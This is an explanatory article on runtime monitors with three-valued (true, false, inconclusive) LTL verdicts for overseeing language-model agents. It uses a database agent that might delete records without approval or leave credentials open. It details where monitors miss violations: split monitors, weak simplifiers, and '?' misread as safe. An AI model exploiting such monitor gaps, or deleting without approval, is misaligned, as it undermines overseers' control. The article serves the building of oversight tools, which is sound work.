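# Runtime monitors with inconclusive verdicts for checking agent behaviour online

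## What a runtime monitor reads and what it checks

A runtime monitor is a program that observes another system while it runs and reports whether its behaviour meets a stated requirement. The field, runtime verification, got its name from a workshop in 2001. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu, at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed an early tool that looked for deadlocks and similar faults in Java programs by analysing single executions. More recently, monitors have been applied to language-model agents, which are language models that pursue a task by calling tools (a command line, a database, a mail account), reading the results and choosing the next call.

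The monitor reads a trace, which is a sequence of events. For an agent, the events are mostly tool calls and their results. At any moment the monitor has only a finite opening part of the trace, called the prefix. Any sequence of events that could follow it is a continuation. The monitor checks the trace against a requirement, called the policy (computer scientists more often say "property"). Formally, a policy is the set of all infinite traces that meet the requirement.

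Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, defend the use of infinite traces on the ground that only the observation is finite. The behaviour continues after the last event the monitor has read, so a definition that treated the prefix as a completed run would apply the verdict to the wrong object. A run that does end, as when someone switches the agent off, fits the same scheme if it is padded with an infinite sequence of empty events.

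### Monitoring, model checking and testing

In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart contrast monitoring with model checking. Model checking starts from a complete description of a system and determines, before the system runs, whether every possible trace satisfies the policy. This is a strong result, but it requires an accurate description, and the number of states to explore often grows beyond what a computer can handle. A monitor checks only whether one particular trace satisfies the policy, and it can do so even when nobody can describe the system's internals.

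In a system with finitely many states, an execution that returns to an earlier state can repeat the same loop forever. Some forms of model checking use this to draw conclusions about infinite traces from finite ones. A monitor usually sees only a few variables rather than the whole state, so a repetition in the trace doesn't show that the execution can loop forever. For example, an agent that sends the same database query twice has more text in its context the second time, so its third call may be different.

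Testing resembles runtime monitoring more closely. In the simplest tests, an engineer chooses a finite set of inputs, writes down the expected outputs and compares them with the actual ones. Some testers instead attach an oracle, a checker that judges outputs as they appear, and Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle acts as a monitor. Testers usually write the oracle directly and choose inputs carefully to exercise the system well, whereas people who build monitors generate the checker from a formal policy and take the inputs as they come. Both methods cover only some executions, so neither can prove that the whole system is correct.

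A monitor can work offline, on a recorded log, or online, reading each event as it happens. An online monitor becomes part of the running system and slows it down, so its overhead must be low, but it can raise an alarm while there is still time to intervene.

Much of the case for monitoring language-model agents is that formally verifying them before deployment is impractical. Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that this is because language models are stochastic, change with every update and reason in ways that outsiders cannot inspect. Their outputs can still be observed, so a monitor can check them against a policy. The paper presents a vision and reports no experiments, but its premise is hard to dispute, because nobody has a description of a large language model that would let them list what an agent built on it will do.

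### Why an agent's trace is unfinished

Because the monitor has no description of the agent, it must also allow for every possible continuation of a run. When an ordinary program opens a file, the instruction that closes it is often a few lines further down, where a reader of the code can find it. An agent that has obtained an access key releases it only if the model makes the call to do so, perhaps several hundred events later.

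This would matter little if agents worked for a minute at a time, since one could check the log at the end. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks how long a task agents can manage. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). Citing an account in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

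The week measures human working time, not the number of tool calls, and an agent may need far less time. Still, a task of that size will usually leave a long trace, and the agent may delete files and use credentials long before the trace ends. Anyone who waits for the complete trace will learn of a wrong deletion too late to prevent it.

### Writing policies down

Suppose an agent has the job of clearing old records out of a company's database. One event occurs per step, and there are six kinds:

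- *approve*: a person approves the deletion;
- *delete*: the agent deletes records;
- *open*: the agent obtains a temporary credential, a short-lived key to the database;
- *close*: the agent gives the credential up;
- *report*: the agent sends an account of its work;
- *other*: anything else.

In one run the agent produces the trace *other, open, approve, delete, close, report*.

The usual notation for policies over such traces is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which goes back to a paper by Amir Pnueli in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false at each position of an infinite trace. The name of an event is true at the positions where that event occurs. The signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and → stand for "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and the temporal operators refer to what comes later:

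- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the following position.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds at this position or at some later one.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds at this position and at every later one.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds at this position or at some later one, and φ holds at every position before that, starting from this one.
- φ W ψ ("weak until"): either φ U ψ holds, or φ holds for ever and ψ need never come. In symbols, (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

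A trace meets the policy if the formula holds at its first position. Five policies for the database agent are then:

- P1, no deletion before an approval: (¬delete) W approve
- P2, a report at some point: F report
- P3, the agent eventually closes every credential it opens: G(open → F close)
- P4, the same with the close due within three events: G(open → (X close ∨ XX close ∨ XXX close))
- P5, P1 and P3 together: P1 ∧ P3

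The choice of W over U in P1 matters because U requires its second part to happen eventually. Under (¬delete) U approve, an agent that never deletes anything would still violate the policy if no approval ever came, which few people who write a rule about deletions intend.

The formulas are also less precise than the English in two places. Under P1, a single approval covers every later deletion. Under P3, a single *close* satisfies the requirement for every earlier *open*, even if the agent held two credentials, because the events carry no names. A practical tool would run a separate copy of the policy for each credential, but the example assumes that the agent holds one at a time.

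In the trace above, the approval comes at the third event and the deletion at the fourth, so P1 holds. The agent opens its credential at the second event and closes it at the fifth, the last moment that P4 permits. The report that P2 requires arrives at the sixth.

### Good and bad prefixes

A prefix u is a bad prefix for a policy if every infinite continuation of u violates the policy, and a good prefix if every infinite continuation meets it. Bauer and colleagues take both terms from Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi. For P1, a trace that begins with *delete* has a bad prefix of length one, since no later approval can undo the violation. In the example run, *other, open, approve* is a good prefix for P1, because no event after the approval can violate the policy.

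Any extension of a bad prefix is also bad, and the same holds for good prefixes. If a trace has a bad prefix, the shortest one therefore marks the earliest point at which the events alone prove a violation. For example, a policy might require a report eventually and forbid any report after a deletion. If the agent deletes before it has reported, the prefix is already bad, because a later report would break the ban and never reporting would violate the reporting requirement. Amjad and colleagues write that such a prefix makes the outcome inevitable "even if it hasn't happened yet".

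Good and bad prefixes formalize Leslie Lamport's informal distinction between safety policies, which require that nothing bad happens, and liveness policies, which require that something good eventually happens. Every trace that violates a safety policy has a bad prefix, so every violation is detectable after finitely many events. Every trace that meets a guarantee policy, also known as a co-safety policy, has a good prefix. A liveness policy has no bad prefixes, because any finite run can continue in a way that meets the policy.

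| Policy | Class | A good prefix | A bad prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, no deletion before an approval | safety | *approve* | *delete* |
| P2, a report at some point | guarantee and liveness | *report* | none |
| P3, every credential closed eventually | liveness | none | none |
| P4, every credential closed within three events | safety | none | *open, other, other, other* |
| P5, P1 and P3 together | none of the three | none | *delete* |

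A policy can belong to more than one class, as P2 does. P2 is a guarantee policy because a single report satisfies it permanently. It is also a liveness policy because no period without a report can violate it, however long, since the report may still come.

P3 is awkward to monitor because no prefix is good or bad for it. After any prefix, the agent could close its credential and never open another, which satisfies P3, or it could open a credential and keep acting forever without closing it, which violates P3. The argument carries over from Amjad and colleagues' discussion of the general form of P3, in which every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement.

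Adding a deadline makes violations detectable. Once three events have passed after an *open* without a *close*, P4 has failed regardless of what follows, so P4 is a safety policy. But an agent that closes its credential at the fourth event also violates P4, even though it may have done no harm.

P5 falls outside all three classes. A deletion before the approval refutes it, so it is not a liveness policy. An agent that leaves a credential open forever also violates it, but no finite prefix of that trace proves the violation, so it is not a safety policy. It has no good prefixes, so it is not a guarantee policy either. Such mixtures are ordinary. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every policy is the intersection of a safety policy and a liveness policy, and Amjad and colleagues prove the same theorem another way. In P5 the two parts are already separate.

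### Why true and false are too few

If a monitor for P1 must output either "true" or "false" after each event, it has to give a verdict after the first event, *other*, when the agent has deleted nothing and nobody has approved anything. If it outputs "true", the next event may still be a deletion, which would violate P1. If it outputs "false", it reports a violation when the agent has broken no rule, and an approval at the next step would satisfy P1 permanently. The second event, *open*, changes nothing. The evidence supports a verdict only after the third event, *approve*. Bauer and colleagues use a similar rule, that nothing bad may happen before a program has finished initialising, to argue that "only two truth values lead to misleading results".

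A two-valued monitor can instead output "violated" once the prefix is bad and "no violation so far" in every other case. Marcelo d'Amorim and Grigore Roşu built a monitor that separates prefixes this way, and its reports are never premature. Bauer and colleagues object that the second output covers two different situations. Before the approval, the next event may violate P1, but afterwards P1 holds whatever the agent does, and an operator could switch the monitor off. The output is even less informative for P2, because no prefix can refute the duty to report. The monitor would output "no violation so far" for the entire run, both before and after the report.

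A monitor can never conclude that P3 is true or false. While the credential is open, the agent may still close it, so "false" would be premature. "True" would be premature even after the close, because the agent may open another credential and abandon it. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix ugly when, as here, no further events can turn it into a good or a bad one. They add a third verdict, "inconclusive", for every prefix that is neither good nor bad, including the ugly ones.

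## The three-valued verdict: true, false or inconclusive

"Inconclusive" is one of three verdicts in LTL3, a semantics that Bauer and colleagues first proposed in the mid-2000s. LTL3 keeps the formulas of LTL and their meaning on infinite traces, and adds a rule for the finite prefix that a monitor has read so far. Let u be that prefix, w an infinite sequence of events, and uw the trace in which w follows u. For a policy φ, the verdict on u is

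- true, if uw satisfies φ for every w;
- false, if uw violates φ for every w;
- inconclusive, written "?", in all other cases.

A good prefix, whose every continuation satisfies the policy, receives "true". A bad prefix, whose every continuation violates the policy, receives "false". A prefix receives "?" when at least one continuation satisfies the policy and at least one violates it.

The rule depends only on which infinite traces satisfy the policy. Equivalent LTL formulas therefore always get the same verdicts, so an engineer can simplify a formula without changing the monitor's output. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) point out in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* that some older semantics for finite traces lack this property.

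### Impartiality and anticipation

The same paper sets out four maxims for interpreting LTL on the prefix of a running system. Two of them, impartiality and anticipation, determine when a monitor may output "true" or "false". The other two, on negation and the next operator, matter mainly for the four-valued verdicts discussed later.

Impartiality requires the monitor to output "true" only if every continuation of the prefix satisfies the policy, and "false" only if every continuation violates it. A two-valued semantics cannot meet this requirement, because after a prefix such as *other*, some continuations satisfy P1 (no deletion before an approval) and others violate it, so neither verdict is allowed.

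Anticipation requires the monitor to output "true" as soon as every continuation satisfies the policy, and "false" as soon as every continuation violates it. For example, a policy might require a report eventually and forbid any report after a deletion. If the agent deletes before reporting, it can no longer satisfy the policy, so the monitor must output "false" immediately. A monitor that waited for the forbidden report would never reach a verdict if the agent never sent one.

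A monitor that outputs "?" after every event satisfies impartiality but is useless, so the second maxim, anticipation, is also needed. Impartiality requires that a prefix with the verdict "true" be good, and anticipation requires that a good prefix have the verdict "true". The same holds for "false" and bad prefixes. Any semantics that satisfies both maxims therefore agrees with LTL3 on every final verdict and can differ only in its verdicts on the prefixes that LTL3 marks "?".

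Despite its name, anticipation involves no forecasting. If the database agent writes in its notes that it is about to delete records without asking, the monitor records one more *other* event, and P1 remains "?" because an approval could still come next.

A final verdict never changes, because every extension of a good prefix is good and every extension of a bad prefix is bad. A monitor's output over a whole run can therefore take only three forms: "?" forever, "?" for a while and then "true" forever, or "?" for a while and then "false" forever. (The first stretch can be empty, if the policy is trivially true or impossible to meet.)

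### Verdicts on the database agent's runs

For the run *other, open, approve, delete, close, report*, the five policies receive these verdicts:

| After the event | P1: no deletion before an approval | P2: a report at some point | P3: every credential closed eventually | P4: every credential closed within three events | P5: P1 and P3 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no event yet) | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
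| 1. *other* | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 2. *open* | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 3. *approve* | true | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 4. *delete* | true | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 5. *close* | true | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 6. *report* | true | true | ? | ? | ? |

The agent has done nothing wrong, yet three of the five policies stay inconclusive throughout. P4 is inconclusive because the agent could still open another credential at the seventh event and keep it too long. P5 includes P3, so the approval settles only half of P5.

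On the run *other, open, delete, approve*, the verdicts for P1 are "?", "?", "false" and "false". P1 becomes false at the third event, and the approval comes too late to change this. P5, which includes P1, also becomes false at the third event.

In the run *open, approve, delete, other, close*, P4 requires the agent to close the credential by the fourth event. The fourth event is *other*, so P4 becomes false there and stays false even though the agent closes the credential one event later. P1 becomes true at the second event and stays true.

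Bauer and colleagues use an initialisation rule with the same form as P1. A C++ program sets up its static objects before the main function starts, in an order that the language does not define. A thread that starts during this phase may rely on a lock that does not exist yet. Their rule is therefore (¬spawn) U init, which means that no new thread may start until initialisation has finished.

Their formula uses U, whereas P1 uses W. This changes the policy but not the monitor's output, because both versions of P1 have the same good and bad prefixes. They disagree only about an infinite run without deletions or approvals, and on that run both monitors output "?" forever. An engineer who wrote U by mistake could not discover the mistake from the verdicts.

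All these verdicts assume that the order of events in the trace is meaningful. When an agent issues several tool calls at once, the order in the log may reflect only which result came back first. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) extends the three-valued definition to this setting. The engineer declares which pairs of actions are independent. The policy language then cannot distinguish between two traces that differ only in the order of independent actions, so the monitor gives the same verdict on both. For example, an engineer who declared approvals and deletions independent could not state P1 in this language, because *approve, delete* satisfies P1 and *delete, approve* violates it. In the worst case, the monitor's size grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials as the policy nests "until" operators more deeply.

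### Why the verdicts on the parts are not enough

In LTL3, monitoring the parts of a compound policy and combining their verdicts does not always give the correct verdict for the whole policy, even for very small formulas. This method works in ordinary LTL because the truth of "φ or ψ" on an infinite trace depends only on the truth of φ and the truth of ψ.

Before the first event, the verdicts on "approve" and "¬approve" are both "?". The verdict on "approve ∨ ¬approve" is "true", though, because every possible first event either is an approval or is not. By contrast, the verdict on "delete" is also "?", and the verdict on "approve ∨ delete" is "?" because the first event might be *open*. Joining two "?" verdicts with "or" can therefore give either "true" or "?", so a truth table can't determine the verdict on an "or" formula from the verdicts on its parts.

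Bauer and colleagues order the verdicts as false, then "?", then true, and define "or" as the higher of two values. This definition gives "?" for both formulas, which is wrong for the first. They conclude that LTL3 has no inductive definition, meaning one that works up from the smallest parts of a formula to the whole.

The same problem arises with "and", where it can matter more in practice. Suppose a company runs two separate monitors for its database agent. One checks P2, that a report comes eventually. The other checks G(delete → G ¬report), that no report follows a deletion. The agent produces *other, delete*. P2 is "?" because a report may still come. The second policy is also "?" because the agent may never send one. But the agent can no longer satisfy both, so a monitor for the conjunction would output "false" at the deletion. The separate monitors raise no alarm unless the agent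 later sends the forbidden report.

An "or" is true if any part is true, and an "and" is false if any part is false, whatever else happens. A monitor that combines the parts' verdicts by these rules therefore never gives a wrong "true" or "false", so it stays impartial. It can err only by answering "inconclusive" when the events already justify "true" or "false", so it loses anticipation.

### Definitive prefixes

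In *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) show how to build the meaning of a compound formula from the meanings of its parts. They assign sets of traces to each formula, whereas the earlier approach assigned one verdict to each prefix.

The three verdicts are based on definitive prefixes. A trace t, finite or infinite, is definitive for a policy if every infinite extension of t satisfies the policy. A finite trace is therefore definitive exactly when it is a good prefix. An infinite trace has no extension but itself, so it is definitive exactly when it satisfies the policy. Each formula is assigned two sets of traces, those that are enough to establish it and those that are enough to refute it. A finite prefix in the first set has the verdict "true", one in the second has the verdict "false", and one in neither has the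 verdict "?".

The sets for a compound formula come from the sets for its parts:

| Formula | Traces that establish it | Traces that refute it |
|---|---|---|
| ¬φ | those that refute φ | those that establish φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | those that establish both φ and ψ | the definitive union of those that refute φ and those that refute ψ |
| φ ∨ ψ | the definitive union of those that establish φ and those that establish ψ | those that refute both φ and ψ |
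| X φ | those that establish φ once the first event is removed | those that refute φ once the first event is removed |

The definitive union corrects the truth table. It consists of the ordinary union of two sets plus every finite prefix whose infinite extensions all lie in that union. For "φ U ψ", the construction repeats the steps for "and" and "next". It starts with the traces that establish ψ at once, then takes those that establish φ now and ψ one event later, and so on, and forms the definitive union of all these sets.

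For the formula "approve ∨ ¬approve", traces that begin with *approve* establish the first part, and traces that begin with any other event establish the second. The empty trace establishes neither, but each of its infinite extensions begins in one of these two ways. The definitive union therefore includes the empty trace, and the verdict before the first event is "true". For "approve ∨ delete", some extensions of the empty trace begin with *open*. These are outside the union, so the empty trace is too, and the verdict is "?".

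The method also detects the conflict between the two reporting rules. No finite trace refutes P2, but every infinite trace without a report does. Any trace with a report after a deletion refutes the other rule. After *other, delete*, each infinite extension either contains no report or contains one after the deletion, so it belongs to one of the two sets of refuting traces. The definitive union therefore contains *other, delete*, and the conjunction is false. The method needs the infinite traces because one that kept only finite traces would record nothing for P2.

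Amjad and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this refutes Bauer and colleagues, though they granted in the same paper that the impossibility claim holds for the definition by truth values. In the extended version of August 2026, they no longer speak of a refutation and keep only the narrower point. That seems right, because nobody can compute the verdict on a compound formula from the verdicts on its parts, and the new semantics does not do so. It works because the sets record how a formula would evaluate on every trace, which is far more information than one verdict on one prefix. These sets are usually infinite, so a working monitor needs a finite substitute, such as an automaton or a formula that it rewrites after each event.

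Amjad and colleagues prove that their sets give exactly the same verdicts as the original LTL3 definition, and that restricting the sets to infinite traces gives ordinary LTL. They checked the proofs with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical arguments line by line.

This supports Amjad and colleagues' view that LTL3 has only two truth values and assigns neither to some prefixes. They call "?" a "computational placeholder", whereas the earlier presentation treats it as a third truth value, midway between false and true. The verdicts are identical on either view, but theirs makes the failure of the truth table less surprising, because knowing that each part of a formula has no truth value does not determine whether the whole formula has one. Their view also fits the fact that "φ or not φ" is true on every prefix in LTL3, as it is in two-valued logic. The practical advice for someone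 writing the software around a monitor is to avoid using "?" in further logical operations as if it were a value like the others.

### What "?" leaves open

When the LTL3 verdict on a policy is "?", the verdict on its negation is also "?", because any continuation that satisfies one violates the other. So "?" cannot mean that a policy holds so far. If it did, both P1 and its negation would hold so far after the database agent's first event. People who see "?" on a screen for hours may still start to misread it as "fine so far".

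Distinguishing satisfied policies from open ones can also take more information than detecting violations, as Ferrando notes in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), which presents AgenticRV, a system that connects different monitors to language-model agents. For example, an engineer could send the monitor for P1 a signal only when the agent deletes without prior approval. The monitor would detect every violation, but it would receive nothing after either *other* or *other, approve*. It therefore couldn't distinguish the two, although P1 is "?" after the first and "true" after the second.

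A long series of "?" verdicts does not mean that a violation is unlikely. The verdict cannot be "true" while any possible continuation violates the policy, however improbable that continuation is, and it cannot be "false" while any continuation satisfies it. P2 is "?" whether ten or ten thousand events have passed without a report. For many policies, the output carries no information. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) cites a count by Bauer and colleagues in which 43 of 97 formulas, drawn from a collection of common specification patterns, are "?" on every possible prefix.

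The verdict also does not show how close a violation is. In the first run above, P4 is "?" after both the fourth and fifth events. After the fourth, the credential is still open and the deadline is one event away, so five of the six possible next events would make P4 false. After the fifth, the agent has closed the credential, so no single event could make P4 false.

A "?" verdict also does not mean that a property is as likely to hold as to fail. Suppose that at each step an agent asks for and receives an approval with probability a, and deletes with probability d, regardless of what came before. If neither has happened yet, the probability that the approval comes first, making P1 true, is a/(a + d). This is about 95% for a careful agent with a = 0.2 and d = 0.01, and about 5% for a reckless one with the two values swapped. Both agents get "?" on P1 after *other, open*.

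The monitor cannot distinguish them because a and d describe the agent, whereas the LTL3 definition refers only to the prefix and the policy. Fischer observes that the probability of a run satisfying a policy is undefined without assuming a distribution over the systems that might have produced the prefix. Fischer considers this assumption inadequate for systems that engineers design rather than draw at random.

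## How the monitor computes its verdict

LTL3 defines the verdict on a prefix in terms of all its infinite continuations, which no program can check one by one. Engineers avoid this in two main ways. They can translate the policy, before the agent starts, into a finite machine whose current state determines the verdict, or they can keep the policy as a formula and rewrite it after each event.

### From the policy to a finite-state machine

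Bauer and colleagues begin with two Büchi automata, one for the policy and one for its negation. A Büchi automaton has finitely many states, some of which are accepting. It reads one event at a time and follows a transition that the event allows. There may be several such transitions, or none. The automaton accepts an infinite trace if some path through its states visits an accepting state infinitely often. A standard translation turns any LTL formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. Applying the translation to the negated formula gives the second automaton.

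For P1, (¬delete) W approve, each automaton needs only two states:

- The automaton for P1 starts in *waiting*. An approval takes it to *approved*, where it stays whatever happens. A deletion in *waiting* has no transition, and every other event leaves it in *waiting*. Both states are accepting, because an agent that never deletes satisfies P1 even without an approval.
- The automaton for the negation starts in *watching*. A deletion takes it to *violated*, where it stays. An approval in *watching* has no transition, and every other event leaves it in *watching*. Only *violated* is accepting.

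The next step is to mark every state from which the automaton accepts at least one infinite trace. These are the states that lead to a cycle through an accepting state, and an algorithm can find them in time proportional to the automaton's size. Here all four states get a mark, including *watching*, which is not accepting but leads to *violated* after a deletion.

The marks reduce a question about infinite traces to one about finite prefixes. If a prefix can bring the policy's automaton to a marked state, some continuation satisfies the policy. Otherwise every continuation violates it, and the verdict is "false". Likewise, the verdict is "true" if the prefix cannot bring the negation's automaton to a marked state, because then no continuation violates the policy. Both therefore work as ordinary automata on finite words, with the marked states as accepting states. The policy's automaton accepts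 every prefix except the bad ones, and the negation's automaton accepts every prefix except the good ones.

This step also explains why P1 and its variant with U produce the same verdicts. In the automaton for (¬delete) U approve, *waiting* is not accepting, because the formula requires an approval. It still gets a mark, since an approval would lead to *approved*, and the later steps use only the marks.

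The two automata must then be made deterministic, so that each state has exactly one next state for each event. This is always possible for automata on finite words but not for Büchi automata, so the marking has to come first. In the usual method, the subset construction, each state of the new automaton is the set of states the old one could be in. For P1, this only adds the empty set as a state in each automaton, reached by events that had no transition.

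Finally, the product of the two machines runs them side by side. Its states are pairs, and a pair's verdict is "false" if the first part contains no marked state, "true" if the second contains none, and "?" if both contain one. For P1 there are nine pairs, but only three are reachable from the start:

| State | Verdict | After *approve* | After *delete* | After any other event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
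| A: *waiting* and *watching* | ? | B | C | A |
| B: *approved* and the empty set | true | B | B | B |
| C: the empty set and *violated* | false | C | C | C |

The last step, minimisation, merges states that give the same verdict now and after any further events. The monitor for P1 stays the same because its three states have different verdicts.

Minimisation has more effect on P3, which requires the agent to close every credential eventually. The negation of P3 holds if the agent opens some credential and never closes it. When the agent opens a credential, nothing in the prefix shows whether it will abandon this one, so the negation's automaton is nondeterministic. On *open* it may stay in its first state or move to a second one, in which *close* has no transition. The subset construction tracks both possibilities. The product has two reachable states, one where a credential is open and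 one where none is. Both have the verdict "?", and no sequence of events leads to any other verdict. Minimisation therefore merges them into one, and the finished monitor no longer records whether a credential is open.

### Size and speed

The Büchi automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and the subset construction can increase the size exponentially again. For a formula with n symbols, the monitor may need on the order of 2^(2^n) states. Bauer and colleagues cite a proof by Kupferman and Vardi that some policies require doubly exponential size, whatever construction is used. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018) extends the construction to a version of LTL with more truth values and arrives at the same bound.

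P1 has four symbols, for which the formula gives 65,536 states, but its monitor has only three states. However, small changes in a policy can greatly increase the number of states. P4, which allows three events for closing a credential, needs five states, and the same policy with ten events needs twelve. If a report must instead follow every approval exactly ten events later, the monitor has to track which of the last ten events were approvals. This requires 1,024 states, one for each possible combination, plus one for "false", for a total of 1,025.

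To test realistic policies, Bauer and colleagues used a collection of 447 specifications that Dwyer and colleagues had published in 1999. Of these, 108 were labelled LTL, and 97 of those were usable formulas. The 43 formulas that are "?" on every prefix each yield a monitor with a single state, as P3 does. (The paper later gives 44.) For the other 54, the number of states is in the same range as the length of the formula, and in every case the monitor has fewer states than the two Büchi automata together. Almost all the monitors have fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

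Bauer and colleagues concede that the low numbers reflect the formulas in the collection. But the collection includes rules about which event must come before or after another, and P1 and P3 have these forms. A single policy for an agent is therefore unlikely to need a large monitor, but combining many policies in one monitor can make it very large. If a company has twenty rules like P1, each for a different kind of action with its own approval, one machine for all of them needs over a million states, while twenty separate machines need sixty in total. Separate monitors can miss a conflict between policies, but these rules cannot conflict because they share no events.

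Once the machine exists, the monitor processes each event with one table look-up, however long the trace has become. It stores its current state and can discard the events. Leucker recalls that this feature is called "forgettable past".

Bauer and colleagues' implementation stops before the subset construction. During the run, it keeps the set of states that each nondeterministic automaton could be in and updates both sets after every event. This avoids the second exponential increase in size but takes more work per event. They could also have postponed the earlier steps, but the monitor would then have to check for accepting cycles while the agent is running. They decided against this because the finished monitors were much smaller than the Büchi automata, and they leave open which division of the work is best for a given application.

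### Rewriting the policy after each event

The alternative, formula progression, needs no automaton. It takes a formula and an event and returns a new formula for the rest of the trace. A trace that begins with the event satisfies the old formula if and only if the remainder satisfies the new one. The technique comes from research on automated planning. Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, used it for systems such as cars, in which no single component observes every event. Their local monitors send each other unfinished formulas.

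Let φ′ and ψ′ stand for the results of progressing φ and ψ through the current event. The rules are:

- The name of an event becomes true if that event has just occurred, and false otherwise.
- ¬φ becomes ¬φ′, φ ∧ ψ becomes φ′ ∧ ψ′, and φ ∨ ψ becomes φ′ ∨ ψ′.
- X φ becomes φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)).
- F φ becomes φ′ ∨ F φ.
- G φ becomes φ′ ∧ G φ.

The rule for "until" is that φ U ψ holds at the current position if and only if either ψ holds there, or φ holds there and φ U ψ holds at the next position.

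P2, F report, is short for true U report. After the event *other*, the rule gives false ∨ (true ∧ (true U report)), which simplifies to true U report, so the agent must still report. After the event *report*, the rule gives true ∨ (true ∧ (true U report)), which simplifies to true.

P3 is G(open → F close). After *open*, the part in brackets becomes F close, and the rule for G adds P3 itself for the future, so what remains is F close ∧ P3. A *close* turns F close into true and leaves only P3. On the run *other, open, approve, delete, close, report*, the remaining formulas are:

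| After the event | What remains of P2 | What remains of P3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. *other* | F report | P3 |
| 2. *open* | F report | F close ∧ P3 |
| 3. *approve* | F report | F close ∧ P3 |
| 4. *delete* | F report | F close ∧ P3 |
| 5. *close* | F report | P3 |
| 6. *report* | true | P3 |

The verdict on P3 is "?" throughout, as it is with the automaton, but the remaining formula shows whether the agent has a credential to close. An operator who sees "F close" knows that the agent must still close one.

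Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, apply progression to language-model agents. In their system, TRAC, a labelling component first determines which of the policy's propositions the agent's inputs and outputs make true. Progression then updates the formula. Alamdari et al. leave reasoning about order and timing to progression because they found that language models get worse at it as the events move further apart.

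According to *Sampling-based Decentralized Monitoring for Networked Embedded Systems* (2013), progression has more overhead per event than a deterministic machine, but it needs no translation beforehand and lets the operator change the policy during the run. *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications Semantics, Properties, Analysis, and Simulation* (2018) points out that the overhead is also hard to predict because the formula changes with the events. If the agent opened a hundred credentials in a row, P3 would accumulate a hundred copies of F close unless the program removed duplicates. Bauer and Falcone report that simplifying the formula after each step usually keeps it small, but Amjad and colleagues cite a warning from Roşu and Havelund that it still grows exponentially in some cases.

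### When simplification decides the verdict

Simplification also affects the verdict. After the agent sends its report, the rules turn P2 into true ∨ (true ∧ (true U report)). A monitor that compared this formula with "true" symbol by symbol would find a difference and output "?".

Bauer and Falcone claimed in 2011 that progression gives the LTL3 verdict: "true" if the formula becomes true, "false" if it becomes false, and "?" otherwise. They did not say how good the simplifier has to be. Amjad and colleagues later supplied the condition in a theorem they checked with Isabelle/HOL. The LTL3 verdict is "true" exactly when the remaining formula is a tautology (every trace satisfies it) and "false" exactly when it is a contradiction (no trace satisfies it). Progression therefore agrees with LTL3 if the simplifier recognises every tautology and every contradiction.

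Amjad and colleagues first prove that rewriting the formula through one event preserves which traces establish it and which refute it, then extend this to prefixes of any length by induction. Because the rewriting loses no information, a missed verdict can only come from the simplifier. The theorem doesn't provide a simplifier that meets the condition. They mention a slow way to build one by translating the remaining formula and its negation into Büchi automata and checking whether either accepts no traces, but this brings back much of the work that progression was meant to avoid.

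Many programs use a weaker simplifier that applies a short list of rules, such as replacing true ∧ φ with φ. It can miss tautologies, and Amjad and colleagues give the example (X approve) ∨ (X ¬approve). The second event either is an approval or is not, so the LTL3 verdict is "true" before the run begins. A simplifier that checks only the current position detects the tautology after the first event, when the formula has become approve ∨ ¬approve, so its verdict is one event late.

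In other cases, progression never reaches a verdict. The formula (GF report) ∨ (FG ¬report) means that the agent either sends infinitely many reports or eventually stops for good. Every trace satisfies it, so LTL3 again gives "true" from the start. But progression leaves the formula unchanged after a *report* and turns it into (F report ∧ GF report) ∨ (G ¬report ∨ FG ¬report) after any other event. Unless the simplifier has a rule that FG ¬report is the negation of GF report, it cannot reduce either formula to true, and the monitor outputs "?" for ever.

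Nobody would write a tautology as a policy, but reasonable policies can produce contradictions during a run. For example, the two reporting rules conflict once the agent deletes before reporting. Progression then leaves F report ∧ G ¬report, together with the second rule. A simplifier without a rule for F φ ∧ G ¬φ leaves the formula unchanged, so the monitor outputs "?" instead of "false" until the agent sends the forbidden report, if it ever does.

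The wording of a policy can also affect the verdict when the monitor uses progression. G ¬delete and G(¬delete ∨ F false) are equivalent, since "eventually false" can never hold, and LTL3 gives them the same verdicts. After a deletion, progression reduces the first to false, but the second still contains F false, which progresses to itself after every event. A monitor whose simplifier doesn't replace F false with false will therefore never report the violation.

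Bauer and colleagues describe the same weakness in monitors that look only for what Kupferman and Vardi call informative prefixes. These are bad prefixes that "tell the whole story" of why a formula fails, and whether a prefix is informative depends on how the formula is written. Bauer and colleagues accept that such monitors are useful in many settings, and that users may find an alarm harder to understand when the bad prefix isn't informative. They still prefer to detect every bad prefix, because the alarm then comes as early as possible.

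### A faster evaluation that misses more

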